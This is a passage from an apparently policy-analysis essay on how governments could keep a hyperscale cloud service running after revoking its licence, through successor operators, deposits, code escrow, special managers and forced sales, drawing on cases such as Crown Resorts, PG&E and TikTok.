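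A hyperscaler's plan would need to show which services depend on which others, and the October 2025 outage suggests that even Amazon would struggle to do this. Keeping services running is also harder than in banking, because another bank can honour a customer's balance using its own computers, whereas a cloud customer needs the original software to keep running or has to replace it.

### Separate companies and money set aside

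A successor could take over a local company more easily than part of a global one, if the local company owned the data centres, held the customers' contracts and employed the staff. Amazon has built something close to this in Germany. Its European Sovereign Cloud, which opened in January 2026, has its own German companies and staff who live in the EU, and Amazon designed it to keep working if cut off from the rest of the company. But Amazon still owns it, so a court or regulator would have to transfer control to the successor.

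When issuing a permit, a regulator could also require a deposit to pay for a transition. Suppose a local cloud costs $1 billion a month to run, however many customers it has. Customers initially pay $1.3 billion a month, and they all leave at a steady rate over two years. The operator then spends $24 billion and takes in $15.6 billion, so it needs another $8.4 billion.

Without a deposit, the last customers to leave have to cover the costs that earlier leavers no longer pay. If six out of seven customers had left and costs stayed the same, the rest would have to pay seven times as much. The special managers may not have set UKCloud's price this way, but the example shows how such an increase can happen. A hyperscaler would probably have the money to prevent it, which UKCloud did not.

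### Could a successor run a hyperscale cloud?

A successor could probably keep existing customers' systems running for a while with the local staff, since servers that were already on stayed up through Amazon's October 2025 outage. But disks wear out, security certificates expire and attackers find new flaws, and nobody has kept a hyperscale cloud running for years without the company that wrote its software. A successor without Amazon's engineers might also have taken much longer to end the October 2025 outage.

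The Chinese licence holders that run Amazon's and Microsoft's clouds in China rely on the American companies' technology and support. They are therefore weak evidence that a successor could keep services running if the original provider refused to help.

A copy of the provider's source code would help a successor keep services running. Amazon has promised that some staff of its European Sovereign Cloud will have independent access to the source code they need to maintain it. Microsoft promised in 2025 to keep backup copies of its code in Switzerland, and to give European partners the right to use them if it had to stop serving Europe. Both companies were responding to European fears that Washington might order them to cut off service, but the same copies could be useful after a revocation. They would soon be out of date, though, and a successor would also need the tools that turn the code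 into working software and people who understood millions of lines written by others.

The parent company's home government could make it harder to keep services running. In September 2025 the Dutch government took the power to block decisions at Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker in the Netherlands. China stopped exports from Nexperia's Chinese factory, carmakers in several countries ran short of chips, and the Dutch government suspended its order in November. If a European country seized an American hyperscaler's data centres, the United States could similarly block replacement chips or forbid American engineers to help.

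The handover would also create security risks. The old operator's administrators could still have passwords and backdoors, and the successor might lock out customers by mistake while changing the passwords. AI developers would worry about a new company gaining access to their model weights. A rival hyperscaler would have the skills to take over, but it would also gain control of its competitor's customers and perhaps their secrets.

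A special manager like Crown's would avoid most of these difficulties, because the parent's engineers would stay at work. The manager would sit above the local company's board, approve every large allocation of AI chips and veto decisions that broke the rules, which goes further than a monitorship. The arrangement would still depend on the parent's cooperation, but the parent would lose revenue and its deposit if it let the service fail.

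For a full transfer, a government would need the parent company to accept duties as a condition of the permit, before any violation. The parent could promise two years of updates and technical help after losing control, at a price fixed in advance. The casino operator Crown and its owner, Blackstone, made a similar agreement with Victoria's gambling regulator, the VGCCC. A hyperscaler could break such a promise, but it would have to explain to customers worldwide why it had abandoned some of them.

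### What the owners lose

Keeping a service running may spare its owners much of the penalty. Crown Resorts' shares rose 11% when investors learned that its Melbourne casino would not lose its licence immediately, according to The Edge Singapore. Blackstone bought the company in 2022 for A$13.10 a share, more than it had offered before the inquiry reported. Crown received most of its A$250 million in fines after the sale, so Blackstone paid them rather than the shareholders who had owned Crown during the misconduct.

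Compensation can weaken the penalty further. California's law would pay PG&E's owners "just compensation" for their property, but the amount is disputed. San Francisco, which wants to buy the part of the grid inside the city, has valued it at about $3.4 billion. PG&E told regulators in October 2026 that the purchase would cost $22.5 billion, according to KQED's *San Francisco’s Breakup With PG&E Could Cost $22.5 Billion, Utility Tells State*. That includes $7.6 billion for damage to the rest of its business and $1 billion for physically separating the networks. A hyperscaler could make the same claims about a data centre that shared cables and software with sites abroad.

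But a service can survive while its owners lose heavily. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed, its customers kept their deposits and its shareholders lost almost everything, but because the bank had failed, their shares would have been worth little anyway. TikTok is a better comparison for a profitable company. In 2024 Congress ordered its Chinese owner, ByteDance, to sell the American business or see it banned. President Trump postponed the ban for a year, and in January 2026 ByteDance gave up control to a group of investors that included Oracle, keeping just under 20%. Americans could use the app throughout, apart from a few hours in January 2025. The new company still licenses ByteDance's algorithm for choosing videos, so the transfer did not fully separate the service from its old owner.

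A forced sale could deter the hypothetical hyperscaler. If its business is worth $500 billion and a rushed sale brings in 20% less, its owners lose $100 billion. The unlawful training run is worth $10 billion to them, so if they are certain that detection would lead to a sale, any chance of detection above 10% is enough to deter them. Customers would keep the same machines, software and most of the same engineers, so the regulator would worry far less about harming third parties than if it closed the service.

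Very few buyers could pay $400 billion, and the ones with the most relevant experience are the other hyperscalers. The government could instead let the company sell shares in the business to the public over several years. A spin-off, in which existing shareholders receive shares in a new company, would be easier to arrange, but the government should be wary of it because the business would still have the same owners.
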